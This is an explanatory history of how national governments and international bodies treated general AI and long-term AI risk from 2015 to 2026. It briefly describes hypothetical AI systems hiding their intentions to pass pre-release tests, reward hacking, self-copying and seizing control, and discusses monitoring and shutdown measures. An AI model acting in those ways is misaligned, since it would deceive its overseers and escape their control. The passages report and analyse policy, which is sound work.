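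The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* dates the government's reply to 16 January 2017, about a month after the conventional two-month deadline. The Turing Institute had written to the committee about the proposed commission in October 2016, but ministers did not create the commission. In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy proposed a body to oversee data governance, which was closer to what the government later set up.

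### Advice on building an industry

Between the two parliamentary reports, ministers received two papers on AI from people they had asked for advice. The Government Office for Science published the first in November 2016, under the chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport. It described AI as the analysis of data to model some part of the world and make predictions. It was meant to help officials use such systems well, and it covered productivity, jobs, biased decisions, and who should be accountable when an algorithm helps to make a decision. None of these near-term risks and benefits depends on general AI.

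The computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran an AI company, wrote the second report, published in October 2017. Ministers had asked them how to grow the British AI industry, and their remit did not include long-term risk. They made 18 recommendations, including more master's and doctoral places, "data trusts" through which organisations could share data safely, and an AI Council to coordinate the sector. In April 2018 the government adopted many of their ideas in a deal with the industry worth almost £1 billion in public and private money.

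The AI Council began work in 2019 under Tabitha Goldstaub, an entrepreneur. It was an advisory committee without legal powers, and it focused mainly on skills, data and getting firms to use AI. Its members could discuss general AI, but the council was not created for that purpose.

The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017, its nearest equivalent to the commission that the Commons committee had wanted. When ministers consulted on the centre's role in 2018, they suggested subjects including fairness, transparency and liability. Its first two large reviews were about bias in algorithms and the targeting of people online. The centre's remit covered AI governance in general, so it could have taken up long-term risk, but a small advisory body with urgent questions about bias had little reason to start there. Price had predicted that this would happen to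 a body without an explicit long-term focus. The government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024, by which time a different institution was responsible for long-term risk.

### The Lords report of April 2018

The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017, with Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, as chair. The committee's task was to examine the economic, ethical and social implications of progress in AI, according to its report *AI in the UK* (2018).

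Three weeks later, parliamentarians could hear the arguments about superintelligence at an evening meeting of two all-party groups, informal bodies that any member can join. Martin Rees, who sits in the Lords, chaired it. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* gives the meeting's question as "How do we make AI safe for humans?" The speakers were Bostrom, Shahar Avin of the Cambridge risk centre, Joanna Bryson of Bath University, and Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the subcommittee behind the White House report.

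Bryson, who has long argued that AI is a product and that its makers are responsible for it, also sent the Lords committee five pages of evidence. Bostrom spoke after her at the meeting, and Bryson (2018) later published two corrections she would have made to his talk if she had spoken second. Simon Beard (2017) began the Cambridge centre's submission, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, with the benefits of AI and argued that their distribution mattered as well as their size. A researcher on existential risk had good tactical reasons to start there rather than with extinction, since the committee's terms of reference were economic, ethical and social.

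The committee published its report on 16 April 2018. It distinguished narrow AI from general AI, which it described as a machine with broad cognitive abilities that could match, or at least convincingly simulate, all of a person's intellectual capacities, and perhaps exceed them. The committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but thought the real opportunities and risks were more mundane, though still pressing. Most of its recommendations concerned data, large technology companies, jobs, education and the health service. The law firm Bird & Bird noted that the committee saw no need for a dedicated AI regulator.

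Two of their proposals could have affected general AI anyway. One was a code of five principles, the last of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. This would restrain people who wanted to give a machine such power, but not a machine that acquired it by itself, which was Bostrom's concern. The other was a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a common framework for the ethical development of AI. No such summit took place by then, but Britain hosted one on AI safety in 2023.

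The report belongs at step 1, or at step 2 if read generously, because the committee defined general AI and then set it aside. The government's reply of June 2018 mostly listed what the new council, centre and industry deal would do. The report had made no recommendation on general AI, so ministers did not need to take a position on it. When the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, Clement-Jones praised his committee's "high degree of unanimity" (Parallel Parliament (2018), an online record of debates). A recommendation on superintelligence might have made unanimity harder to achieve.

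### The Ministry of Defence and the meaning of "autonomous"

The Ministry of Defence published two relevant papers in 2018. *Human-Machine Teaming*, published in May, discussed how armed forces could combine soldiers with robots and AI, mostly systems built for particular jobs. *Global Strategic Trends*, published in October, looked ahead to 2050, by which time general AI was more likely than not according to Cotton-Barratt's dates. But the ministry wrote both papers to inform its thinking, and neither committed it to any action on general AI.

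The ministry's definition of an autonomous system had more practical effect. Its 2017 doctrine counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which excluded a missile that picks its own target from a list. Understanding what a commander was trying to achieve and working out how to do it might require something close to general AI. The government could therefore promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving up anything that engineers knew how to build.

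The Lords committee objected that the ministry's definition differed from those of most other governments and asked the ministry to change it. The government replied that it had no plans to do so. The distinction between narrow and general AI weakened the policy, because the promise applied only to machines that did not exist.

### What changed between 2018 and 2023

In January 2021 the AI Council asked for a national strategy, and the government published one that September. In it, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. It pointed out that concern about AI safety was not confined to the fringes of the field, and promised that officials would coordinate assessment of long-term risks across government. This was a clear change from 2018, when ministers had published nothing of the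 kind.

The strategy does not explain the change. Oxford University claimed in REF 2021, a national assessment of university research, that the work of Bostrom and his institute had led to "new policy about future treatment of AI". Universities receive public money partly based on such claims about their own research, so this one needs independent support. The claim also covers the period up to the end of 2020, before the strategy came out. Years of evidence and meetings had plausibly made officials familiar with the subject, but no public document links the sentence on general AI to any of that evidence or those meetings.

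The causes of the much larger change in 2023 are easier to document. On 25 January 2023, two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Osborne had also been a witness in 2016, when members quoted him on jobs and on algorithms that nobody could fully verify. In 2023, according to The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’*, the two researchers warned that AI might wipe out humans as humans had wiped out the dodo.

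The government's white paper of 29 March 2023 proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, with no new law. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official statement listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In early June Sunak announced a summit.

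He explained his reasons in a speech on 26 October. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, people could lose control of AI completely through what some called superintelligence, and he quoted the statement on extinction. The speech is the best evidence of what changed minds. The arguments were much the same as in 2016, but by then the people building the technology were making them publicly, and millions of people had used ChatGPT.

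In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written a newspaper essay against the race to build "God-like AI", was chairing it by 12 September, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). At the summit at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, and Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities and studies how people might lose control of them. British policy now had a budget and a responsible body, which put it at step 4.

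In February 2024 the same Lords committee warned that the government was focusing too narrowly on safety and could "miss out on the AI goldrush", according to LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI to avoid missing out* (2024). Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

### The missing bill

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim in vaguer terms, but no bill followed. In February 2025 ministers changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, though it continued to fund research on alignment and control.

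In the meantime Britain relied on voluntary promises, which companies could break without legal penalty. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Google's release of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had met the safety commitments the company made at a summit in Seoul. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the reply of the minister, Feryal Clark, that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was discussing the commitments with developers.

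Members of the Lords have since pressed the government harder than their committee did in 2018. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later the Lords held a full debate on superintelligence. The engineer Lord Tarassenko used Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence as a system that outperforms all human beings (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

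Westminster Brief recorded another peer reminding ministers of a "promise to consult and legislate" on general AI and superintelligence. The promises of 2024 concerned the most powerful models and did not mention either. The difference could matter in drafting a bill, because a law on the most powerful models would apply at once to systems that already exist, while a law on general AI might not apply until people agreed that such a system existed.

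The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which the Lords committee had thought unnecessary in 2018.

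## China, Japan, South Korea and India, 2016–2018

China set the most ambitious AI targets of any government in these years. Its planners wanted machines that could learn and reason much more broadly than existing ones, but wrote little about how people would keep control of them. Japanese experts addressed control in voluntary draft guidelines for developers. South Korea spent its money on industry and training. An Indian government paper defined superintelligence, then discussed AI for farms and hospitals.

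### China's plan of July 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The usual English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania.

Two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, according to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) by Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Ding also found that the plan built on earlier policies. AI was sixth among 69 tasks in a 2016 industrial plan, and in February 2017 it joined a list of national science "megaprojects", which come with substantial funding.

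The State Council set goals for three dates:

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and a world lead in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
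| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

A trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. Ding calculated that meeting the 2020 target alone would require the core industry to grow tenfold in three years, though he had to rely on a market research firm's estimate of its 2017 size.

Some of the research behind these goals is relevant to general AI, though none of the goals is to build it. The State Council wanted the learning and reflection of "hybrid" intelligence, which combines people and machines, to "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It also wanted machine learning with a strong ability to generalise, an ability JASON had found missing from AI six months earlier.

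Another priority was brain-inspired computing, in which engineers copy the way the brain encodes, recalls and reasons about information. The State Council hoped to build such chips and software that could increase their own intelligence and reason with common sense. DARPA also began to pursue common-sense reasoning a year later.

Research on "autonomous" systems mostly concerned cars, ships, drones, service robots and factories that could work without a driver or operator. These are narrow systems, even when they do something as hard as navigating a harbour in fog.

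China was therefore funding possible components of general AI, as DARPA was. The plan lists eight areas of basic theory, including big data, swarms and quantum computing, and identifies none of them as the route to human-level intelligence. Most of these areas would also have suited a plan aimed only at improving factories.

### Safety, security and "robot alienation"

In the plan, the State Council acknowledged that AI might disrupt employment, privacy, law and international relations. It told officials to work out who is liable when an AI system causes harm, starting with self-driving cars and service robots. They were also to write a code of conduct for people who design AI products and prepare for emergencies. The council also called for an early-warning system to monitor threats and a test platform to help certify AI products.

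Under this section of the plan, officials were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term, which is not how Bostrom would have distinguished the two. Social ethics could include whether people will remain in charge, but it could just as easily mean manners, family life or trust between strangers.

The State Council came closest to mentioning loss of control when it promised, in a phrase on international cooperation, to study "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision". It did not define "robot alienation". The Chinese term, *yihua*, is also the standard translation of Karl Marx's "alienation", in which something people have made gains power over them. That meaning would cover both a machine that escaped its makers' control and a factory whose workers had to keep up with the robots, though the factory is closer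 to what Marx was describing.

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security", according to a translator's note in the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The word can refer to the safety of a car that might misread a stop sign, its security against hackers, or the security of the state.

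The 2025 target for assessing and controlling AI *anquan* is ambiguous, because the word can mean "safety" or "security". DigiChina's translators chose "security", and the context supports them, because the section on monitoring begins with national security and the protection of secrets. "Safety" would make the target sound like a plan to find out whether advanced systems are dangerous, but a regulator could meet it by certifying face-recognition cameras, without ever examining a system for signs of general ability.

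The plan's rating on the scale of commitment depends on what "robot alienation" means. If it means loss of control to a very capable machine, the plan recommends research on the subject and reaches step 3. On a narrower reading, the plan stays at step 0. The narrower reading is safer because the State Council gave the work no budget or deadline and did not mention the idea in its goals. The plan did create an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out its work and a committee to advise on "far-sighted and strategic questions", where the subject could be discussed.

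### From product targets to Xi Jinping's speech

To implement the plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan in December 2017. Ding notes that the ministry brought together 30 leading companies to help set the targets. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the action plan lists specific targets for 2020. Face-recognition systems had to identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time in complex moving scenes, translation between Chinese and English had to be more than 85 percent accurate, and smart televisions had to make up over 90 percent of the television market.

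"Security" in the action plan means cybersecurity. The ministry wanted companies to find software vulnerabilities, detect attacks and share information about threats, especially for smart cars and homes. The action plan mentions neither general AI nor robot alienation, so it is at step 0. This fits one of Ding's main findings, that Chinese agencies, companies and local governments each pursued their own interests within the national plan. The ministry had an interest in promoting products such as televisions, and a phrase in a State Council document did not oblige it to act on that phrase.

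The white paper on AI standards, published in January 2018, went further. Its passages on safety and ethics include a warning that AI systems, once started, can make decisions without further instructions, and that these decisions "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity" (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018). According to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the same ministry, compiled the paper. More than 30 companies and academic bodies took part.

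The white paper gave two reasons for concern. One was that AI, unlike nuclear technology, could spread without expensive infrastructure, so governments could not easily track who was building it. This is now only partly true. The most capable models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, though people can copy a finished model very cheaply.

Their other reason was that a system pursues whatever goals its designers set at the start. They concluded that these goals must match "the interests, ethics, and morals of most humans", so that the system would make relatively safe decisions even in unfamiliar surroundings. This is value alignment, though they didn't use the term. But they made it sound like a matter of choosing decent goals, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes how a cleaning robot could cause harm even though its designers had a decent goal. The white paper also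 offers no way to decide what most humans want, or how a system should treat the rest.

The white paper discusses general AI in a separate section on the concept of AI, where it uses the term "strong AI". It describes this as a machine that really thinks and may be self-aware, which is closer to John Searle's meaning than to the German government's. It reports little progress towards strong AI and cites the US National Science and Technology Council's view that it was at least decades away. The Chinese standards office thus repeated the White House forecast of October 2016 within 15 months, but left out the accompanying proposals for monitoring. The white paper is at step 1 because its warning about unforeseen consequences applies to AI in general and not to strong AI.

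Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, argued that the State Council's plan was important for its aim of shaping AI governance as well as for its technological goals. In April 2018, an international committee on AI standards held its first meeting in Beijing, chaired by a director from the Chinese company Huawei. Such standards can matter because companies follow them to sell their products.

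President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on 31 October 2018 that China had to grasp AI's core technologies "in our own hands", and he encouraged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI. He also asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report. DigiChina had translated the same three Chinese adjectives in the 2017 plan as "safe, reliable, and controllable".

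Xi's remarks are at step 0 because he did not name general AI or describe any way in which people might lose control of it. "Controllable" could refer to that danger, but also to politically awkward uses of AI or dependence on foreign chips.

### What the legislators heard

That autumn, Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the standing committee of China's national legislature. He called human-level intelligence in all areas the field's "grand ultimate goal". He said specialised AI had made great progress, but general AI was "still in its starting phase" (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

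Tan considered the move from specialised to general AI inevitable. As evidence that others were already working on it, he cited the 2016 American research plan, DeepMind's stated aim and a Microsoft laboratory with more than 100 scientists. The American plan had no budget for general AI, but a legislator in Beijing could mistake it for a national programme.

He nevertheless advised patience. He attributed several of the field's past slumps to unrealistic goals and wanted research to proceed in reasonable stages. Sir James Lighthill had told the British government much the same thing 45 years earlier.

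Tan included "loss of control" in a list of social problems, alongside loss of privacy and of moral standards. The full phrase translates as "loss of control over security", but the Chinese word is again *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", so he might have meant safety failures. He did not connect the phrase with general AI. Shortly afterwards, he said the public's misconceptions included the beliefs that robots would rule the world within 30 years and that AI was already as clever as a five-year-old.

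The lecture belongs at step 1. It was a scientist's advice, not policy, but it is better evidence of what senior Chinese officials knew about general AI than Xi's speech is. They had a clear definition of it and a sense that the Americans wanted it, but very little information about its dangers.

### Ding's study and its critics

Tan also told the legislators that, according to Oxford University, China's AI capabilities were roughly half those of the United States. This figure matches Ding's study, which estimated each country's share of world capability in hardware, data, research and commercial AI, and then took the average:

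China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 ≈ 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 ≈ 33.

Ding called the index a first estimate and warned that his measures were imperfect. He measured data, for instance, only by the number of mobile phone users. Tan repeated the result without the warning.

Baidu's chief operating officer, Qi Lu, held that data would matter more than anything else, which would favour China. Ding used his index to test this. Suppose data counts w times as much as each of the other three factors. The two countries are then level when

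20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6,

so w is about 5.2. Data would have to be more than five times as important as hardware, research or companies. (Ding's own wording was "over four times".) This is a useful check on the claim, but it can't rescue a poor measure of data, since a billion phone users do not necessarily produce better training material than a few hundred million.

In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, measured the gap using 30 indicators and gave the United States 44.2 points, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. That put China at nearly three-quarters of the American level rather than half. The choice of indicators makes a large difference, so neither ratio deserves much confidence.

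From 2020 onwards, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET made the more fundamental objection that foreign analysts, by counting papers, chips and start-ups, had missed China's research on brain-inspired AI, which many Chinese scientists saw as a route to general AI. Ding's index would not detect such research. But Hannas and Chang relied heavily on Chinese scientists' stated goals, and researchers who want funding have a reason to state ambitious ones.

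Ding also tried to correct the belief that nobody in China discussed AI safety. His evidence was mixed. Only one of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference worked at a Chinese institution, and none of the 37 researchers with safety grants from the Future of Life Institute did. But a book published that November by the research arm of the internet company Tencent discussed the Asilomar principles in detail. The book called for strong regulation and "controlling spells" for AI, probably an allusion to the spell that restrains the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*. It also argued that leadership on ethics would help China move from follower to leader.

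The first set of figures is a better measure of contact with Western organisations than of concern about AI, because a Chinese researcher could be worried without having been invited to California. The Tencent book is stronger evidence of concern. It shows that within a year of the conference, people close to the industry had read the arguments about superintelligence and taken them seriously.

### China's position since 2018

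China's official documents became more explicit about AI's risks after the first wave of strategies. In June 2019, an expert committee under the science ministry published AI governance principles that called for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced AI. The ministry's 2021 ethical norms added that AI must always remain under human control.

In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention both to developing general AI and to guarding against its risks. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, also covers general-purpose AI such as chatbots. The statement came a few months after ChatGPT's release, so it may have referred to those systems rather than to machines as capable as people.

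The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, gives the plainest official description of long-term risk. It warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are non-binding guidance, which places them at step 3. China's binding rules cover particular services, such as generative AI for the public, and the security of data and networks.

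Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, at only the second Politburo study session on AI. He called for China to master advanced chips and basic software and to build an "autonomously controllable" AI system (CSET's translation), which here means one controlled by China rather than by a foreign supplier. He also repeated that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

The official position is therefore that China should develop general AI and keep it under human control. Chinese regulators have not said what evidence of control a developer must provide before building a more general system, or who could order the developer to stop.

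### Japan's draft guidelines

Japan's government raised the question of how to control AI more than a year before China's plan. In April 2016, its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications prepared a proposal for a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045, and that a growing number of people wanted safeguards against programs "running out of control". It also reported that the government hoped for binding international rules for developers.

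Sanae Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications and later its prime minister, presented eight short principles covering safety, human control, transparency, security, privacy, ethics, accountability and help for users. The ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* describes safety as taking care that AI does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and other people.

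A panel of advisers then spent a year turning the list into guidelines. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) came out on 28 July, eight days after China's plan. It has nine principles, including a new one on making systems work together, and a commentary on each. The conference defined AI as software that can change its own outputs or programs by learning. Its members mainly had narrow AI in mind, but they made the definition broad so that it would also cover general AI if anyone built it.

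The principle of controllability has three practical parts:

- **Testing in advance.** Developers should assess the risk that people will be unable to control a system, for example by trying it in a laboratory or another closed environment before release.
- **Supervision.** They should consider whether people, or other trustworthy AI systems, can monitor the system effectively and receive warnings from it.
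- **Countermeasures.** They should consider whether people could shut the system down, disconnect it from the network or repair it.

The commentary mentions reward hacking and cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Few other government documents of the time linked controlling AI to a specific technical failure.

The safety principle is about physical harm. A company building a patient-lifting robot for a nursing home would first limit the force of the robot's arms, so that it could do little damage even if its software failed. The company would then add automatic brakes, test both measures, and allow for changes in the robot's behaviour as it learned. If the robot had to choose whom to protect in an accident, the company would explain that choice to the home and its residents.

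This is sound engineering advice for such a robot, but it is less adequate for the general AI that the definition could include. A machine that hid its intentions, as Bostrom feared, could pass the laboratory test. Supervision by a second AI system also depends on knowing that system is trustworthy. The conference did not claim to have solved these problems, and it asked developers to do only what the technology allowed.

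The draft did not strictly require developers to do anything. Most of its principles are requests to "pay attention" to something, so a company could have complied by considering an off switch and deciding against it. The draft reaches step 3 because its recommendations on control were meant to apply to general AI too. It has the clearest claim to that rating among the government-sponsored texts from Asia in these years.

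Rules gave way to guidance because the conference, made up of advisers from universities and business, had no power to regulate, and its members did not want to burden developers or hold back a technology that was changing quickly. They described the guidelines as non-binding "soft law". Some companies thought even non-binding guidelines went too far, and Preferred Networks, Japan's best-known deep-learning start-up, reportedly left the discussions because it considered them premature.

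Seeking international agreement also made binding rules harder for Japan to adopt. Japan feared that only its own companies would have to comply, so it needed other countries to agree first. In slides for a UN forum, Tsuchiya (2018) said only that guidelines shared internationally by governments, companies and others "will be helpful". The draft went to the G7 and the OECD as material for discussion.

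Japan's main AI strategy, from March 2017, was a separate document about industry. The conference later wrote principles for people who use AI, and the government adopted broader social principles in 2019 (Ichikawa, 2025). Japan led the G7's work on principles for advanced AI in 2023 and passed an AI law in May 2025 that sets no penalties for companies.

### South Korea after AlphaGo

South Korea's government announced on 17 March 2016 that it would spend 1 trillion won (then about $860 million) on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The government expected companies to add 2.5 trillion won. Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other large firms agreed to help finance a new research institute.

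Park was shocked that a foreign company had built the program, not that a program could beat a champion. The money was for language, vision and other abilities that Korean companies could use in products, and none of it was for research on controlling general AI.

The master plan for an "intelligent information society" followed in December 2016, the month the National Assembly impeached Park. Several ministries wrote the "mid- to long-term" plan together, looking ahead to about 2030, when they thought AI and related technologies might be worth up to 460 trillion won a year to the economy. They expected some people to lose jobs and others to need new skills, so they proposed changes to schools, retraining and welfare. They treated employment more seriously than most other governments had, but assumed that AI would remain a tool.

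The officials also wanted an ethics charter. In 2018 a government agency published voluntary guidelines called the "Seoul PACT", which stands for publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Controllability meant, much as in Japan's draft, that people should be able to deal with a system that malfunctions.

In May 2018 the government of Moon Jae-in announced a five-year, 2.2 trillion won strategy for AI research and development, which aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top four countries in AI by 2022. Its commitments, none of which concerned general AI, were to set up six graduate schools, train about 5,000 specialists, work on AI chips, and run large projects in medicine, defence and public safety.

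South Korea later went further than Japan in regulating AI. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing-power threshold to assess and reduce risks, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### India's definition of superintelligence

In his February 2018 budget speech, India's finance minister asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to lead a national programme on AI. NITI Aayog published a discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, that June. The paper, which uses the hashtag #AIforAll, calls for India to develop AI for poor and middle-income countries as well as for itself.

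India's 2018 *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* began by drawing two distinctions that other governments had tended to merge. The first was between narrow AI and general AI. Narrow AI is limited to one task or a set number of tasks, like the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not have played noughts and crosses. General AI can complete a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments, which makes it much closer to human intelligence. The second was between weak AI, which only appears to think, and strong AI, which has a conscious mind and knows what it is doing.

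NITI Aayog separated breadth from consciousness, which improves on the Chinese white paper because a machine could have either without the other. But it then defined superintelligence as AI that is both general and strong, at the point where it surpasses human intelligence, "if it ever does". By this definition, a machine that outperformed every scientist, military commander and investor would not be superintelligent unless it was also conscious. The definition therefore excludes the dangerous but unconscious machine that worried Nate Soares.

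The definition of general AI also requires only that a system perform a wide range of tasks, even if it performs them worse than humans do. It therefore resembles what people now call general-purpose AI, and current chatbots arguably meet it.

The strategy that follows does not draw on either term. NITI Aayog chose five sectors where it thought AI could do the most good: health care, agriculture, education, cities and infrastructure, and transport. It cited an estimate that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth by 2035. The chapter on ethics deals with bias, privacy and opaque decisions, and proposes an ethics council at each of several new research centres.

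NITI Aayog made one proposal that could have affected general AI, an international agency to work on the "big, audacious problems" of AI. It called this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Governments that built general AI together might have less reason to race one another, as Soares had hoped. But NITI Aayog did not present the agency as a safety measure, and it named no partner, budget or date. The paper stays at step 1, and as a discussion paper it did not bind any ministry.

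In March 2024, India approved an AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, mainly for computing power, data and start-ups. The country's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks but rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

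## The UN, the G7 and the OECD, 2015–2018

Between 2015 and 2018, no forum of governments agreed to do anything about general AI, such as setting up an international agency like the one India's planners had imagined. UN officials organised briefings on superintelligence, but the only UN negotiations on AI risks were about weapons. The G7 and the OECD wrote principles for the kind of AI that companies were already selling. Governments first jointly acknowledged in 2023 that people might lose control of AI.

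### Superintelligence at the UN

On 7 October 2015, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, briefed diplomats at UN headquarters in New York, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Georgia's mission had organised the meeting with UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. It mainly concerned national plans for handling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials. Georgia was the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's help and was offering its experience to others. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) reports that 130 people from more than 65 countries attended.

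Gizmodo Australia described a special discussion of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. UNICRI's own summary does not use the word "superintelligence" and concentrates on terrorists, who might use autonomous machines to deliver dangerous materials. That focus is natural for an institute that studies crime, but Bostrom worried mainly about a machine with a badly chosen goal, which could do harm even if no criminal were involved.

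On 30 November UNICRI held another briefing, this time in The Hague for countries that had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The deputy head of the convention's inspectorate welcomed robots that could detect chemicals where inspectors could not safely go. Participants also recognised that progress towards general AI or superintelligence might pose "societal risks of an existential nature", according to UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015). This statement is step 2 on the scale of commitment, and plainer than most national strategies of the next three years. But it summarises what people said at a side meeting, and no government had to agree to it.

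UNICRI announced a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in 2016 and opened it in The Hague in 2017. The centre's mandate was to improve understanding of the risks and benefits of both technologies by collecting knowledge, training officials and bringing experts together. It could have studied general AI, but it had no power to make rules, and its parent institute relied on voluntary contributions. Its main early partner was Interpol, and the two held a meeting in Singapore in July 2018 on police use of AI. Police forces were already buying AI systems, so the centre had a ready audience for near-term work.

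The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, started its AI for Good summits in Geneva in June 2017 to find uses of AI that would help meet the UN's development goals, such as better health and less hunger. The second summit, in May 2018, had tracks on satellite data, health, cities and trust. Huw Price, who had asked British MPs for a body with an explicit long-term focus, helped run the trust track. The track's projects, however, were mostly about systems that people could use soon. The summits did not produce a negotiated text, and they stay at step 0.

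### The talks on autonomous weapons

The only formal UN negotiations on a danger from AI took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members had discussed lethal autonomous weapons informally since 2014. In December 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017, chaired by the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill.

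General AI fell outside the treaty's scope. The treaty covers weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the delegates asked whether a machine could follow the laws of war and who would answer for its mistakes. Narrow AI is enough to raise both questions. For example, a drone that finds and attacks radar stations without human approval might kill a repair crew. A general AI in a company's laboratory is not a weapon, so even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped anyone from developing general AI.

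China came closest to describing something like general AI. In an April 2018 paper, it proposed five characteristics of the weapons under discussion, including that nobody could stop the device once it had started and that it could learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expected. China was defining what a ban might cover, although these two characteristics sound like a warning about loss of control. Hardly any army would want a weapon that it could not switch off, so a ban limited to such devices would have restricted armies very little. Britain's definition of an autonomous system had a similar effect.

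In August 2018 the group agreed on a list of possible guiding principles. Under these, the laws of war apply to all such weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, developers should assess the risks, and governments should not think of the technology as if it were human. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty, and eight years later it had not agreed on one. Its current mandate runs until the convention's review conference in November 2026.

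### The G7 from Takamatsu to Charlevoix

Sanae Takaichi took her eight principles to the G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016. At the closing press conference, she raised the prospect of general AI, telling reporters it was said that AI's "functionality will some day match human intelligence" (G7, 2016). She treated this as a reason to expect revolutionary change rather than as a danger. She wanted the G7 to work with the OECD, the ITU and others to assess AI's effects and develop principles for building it.

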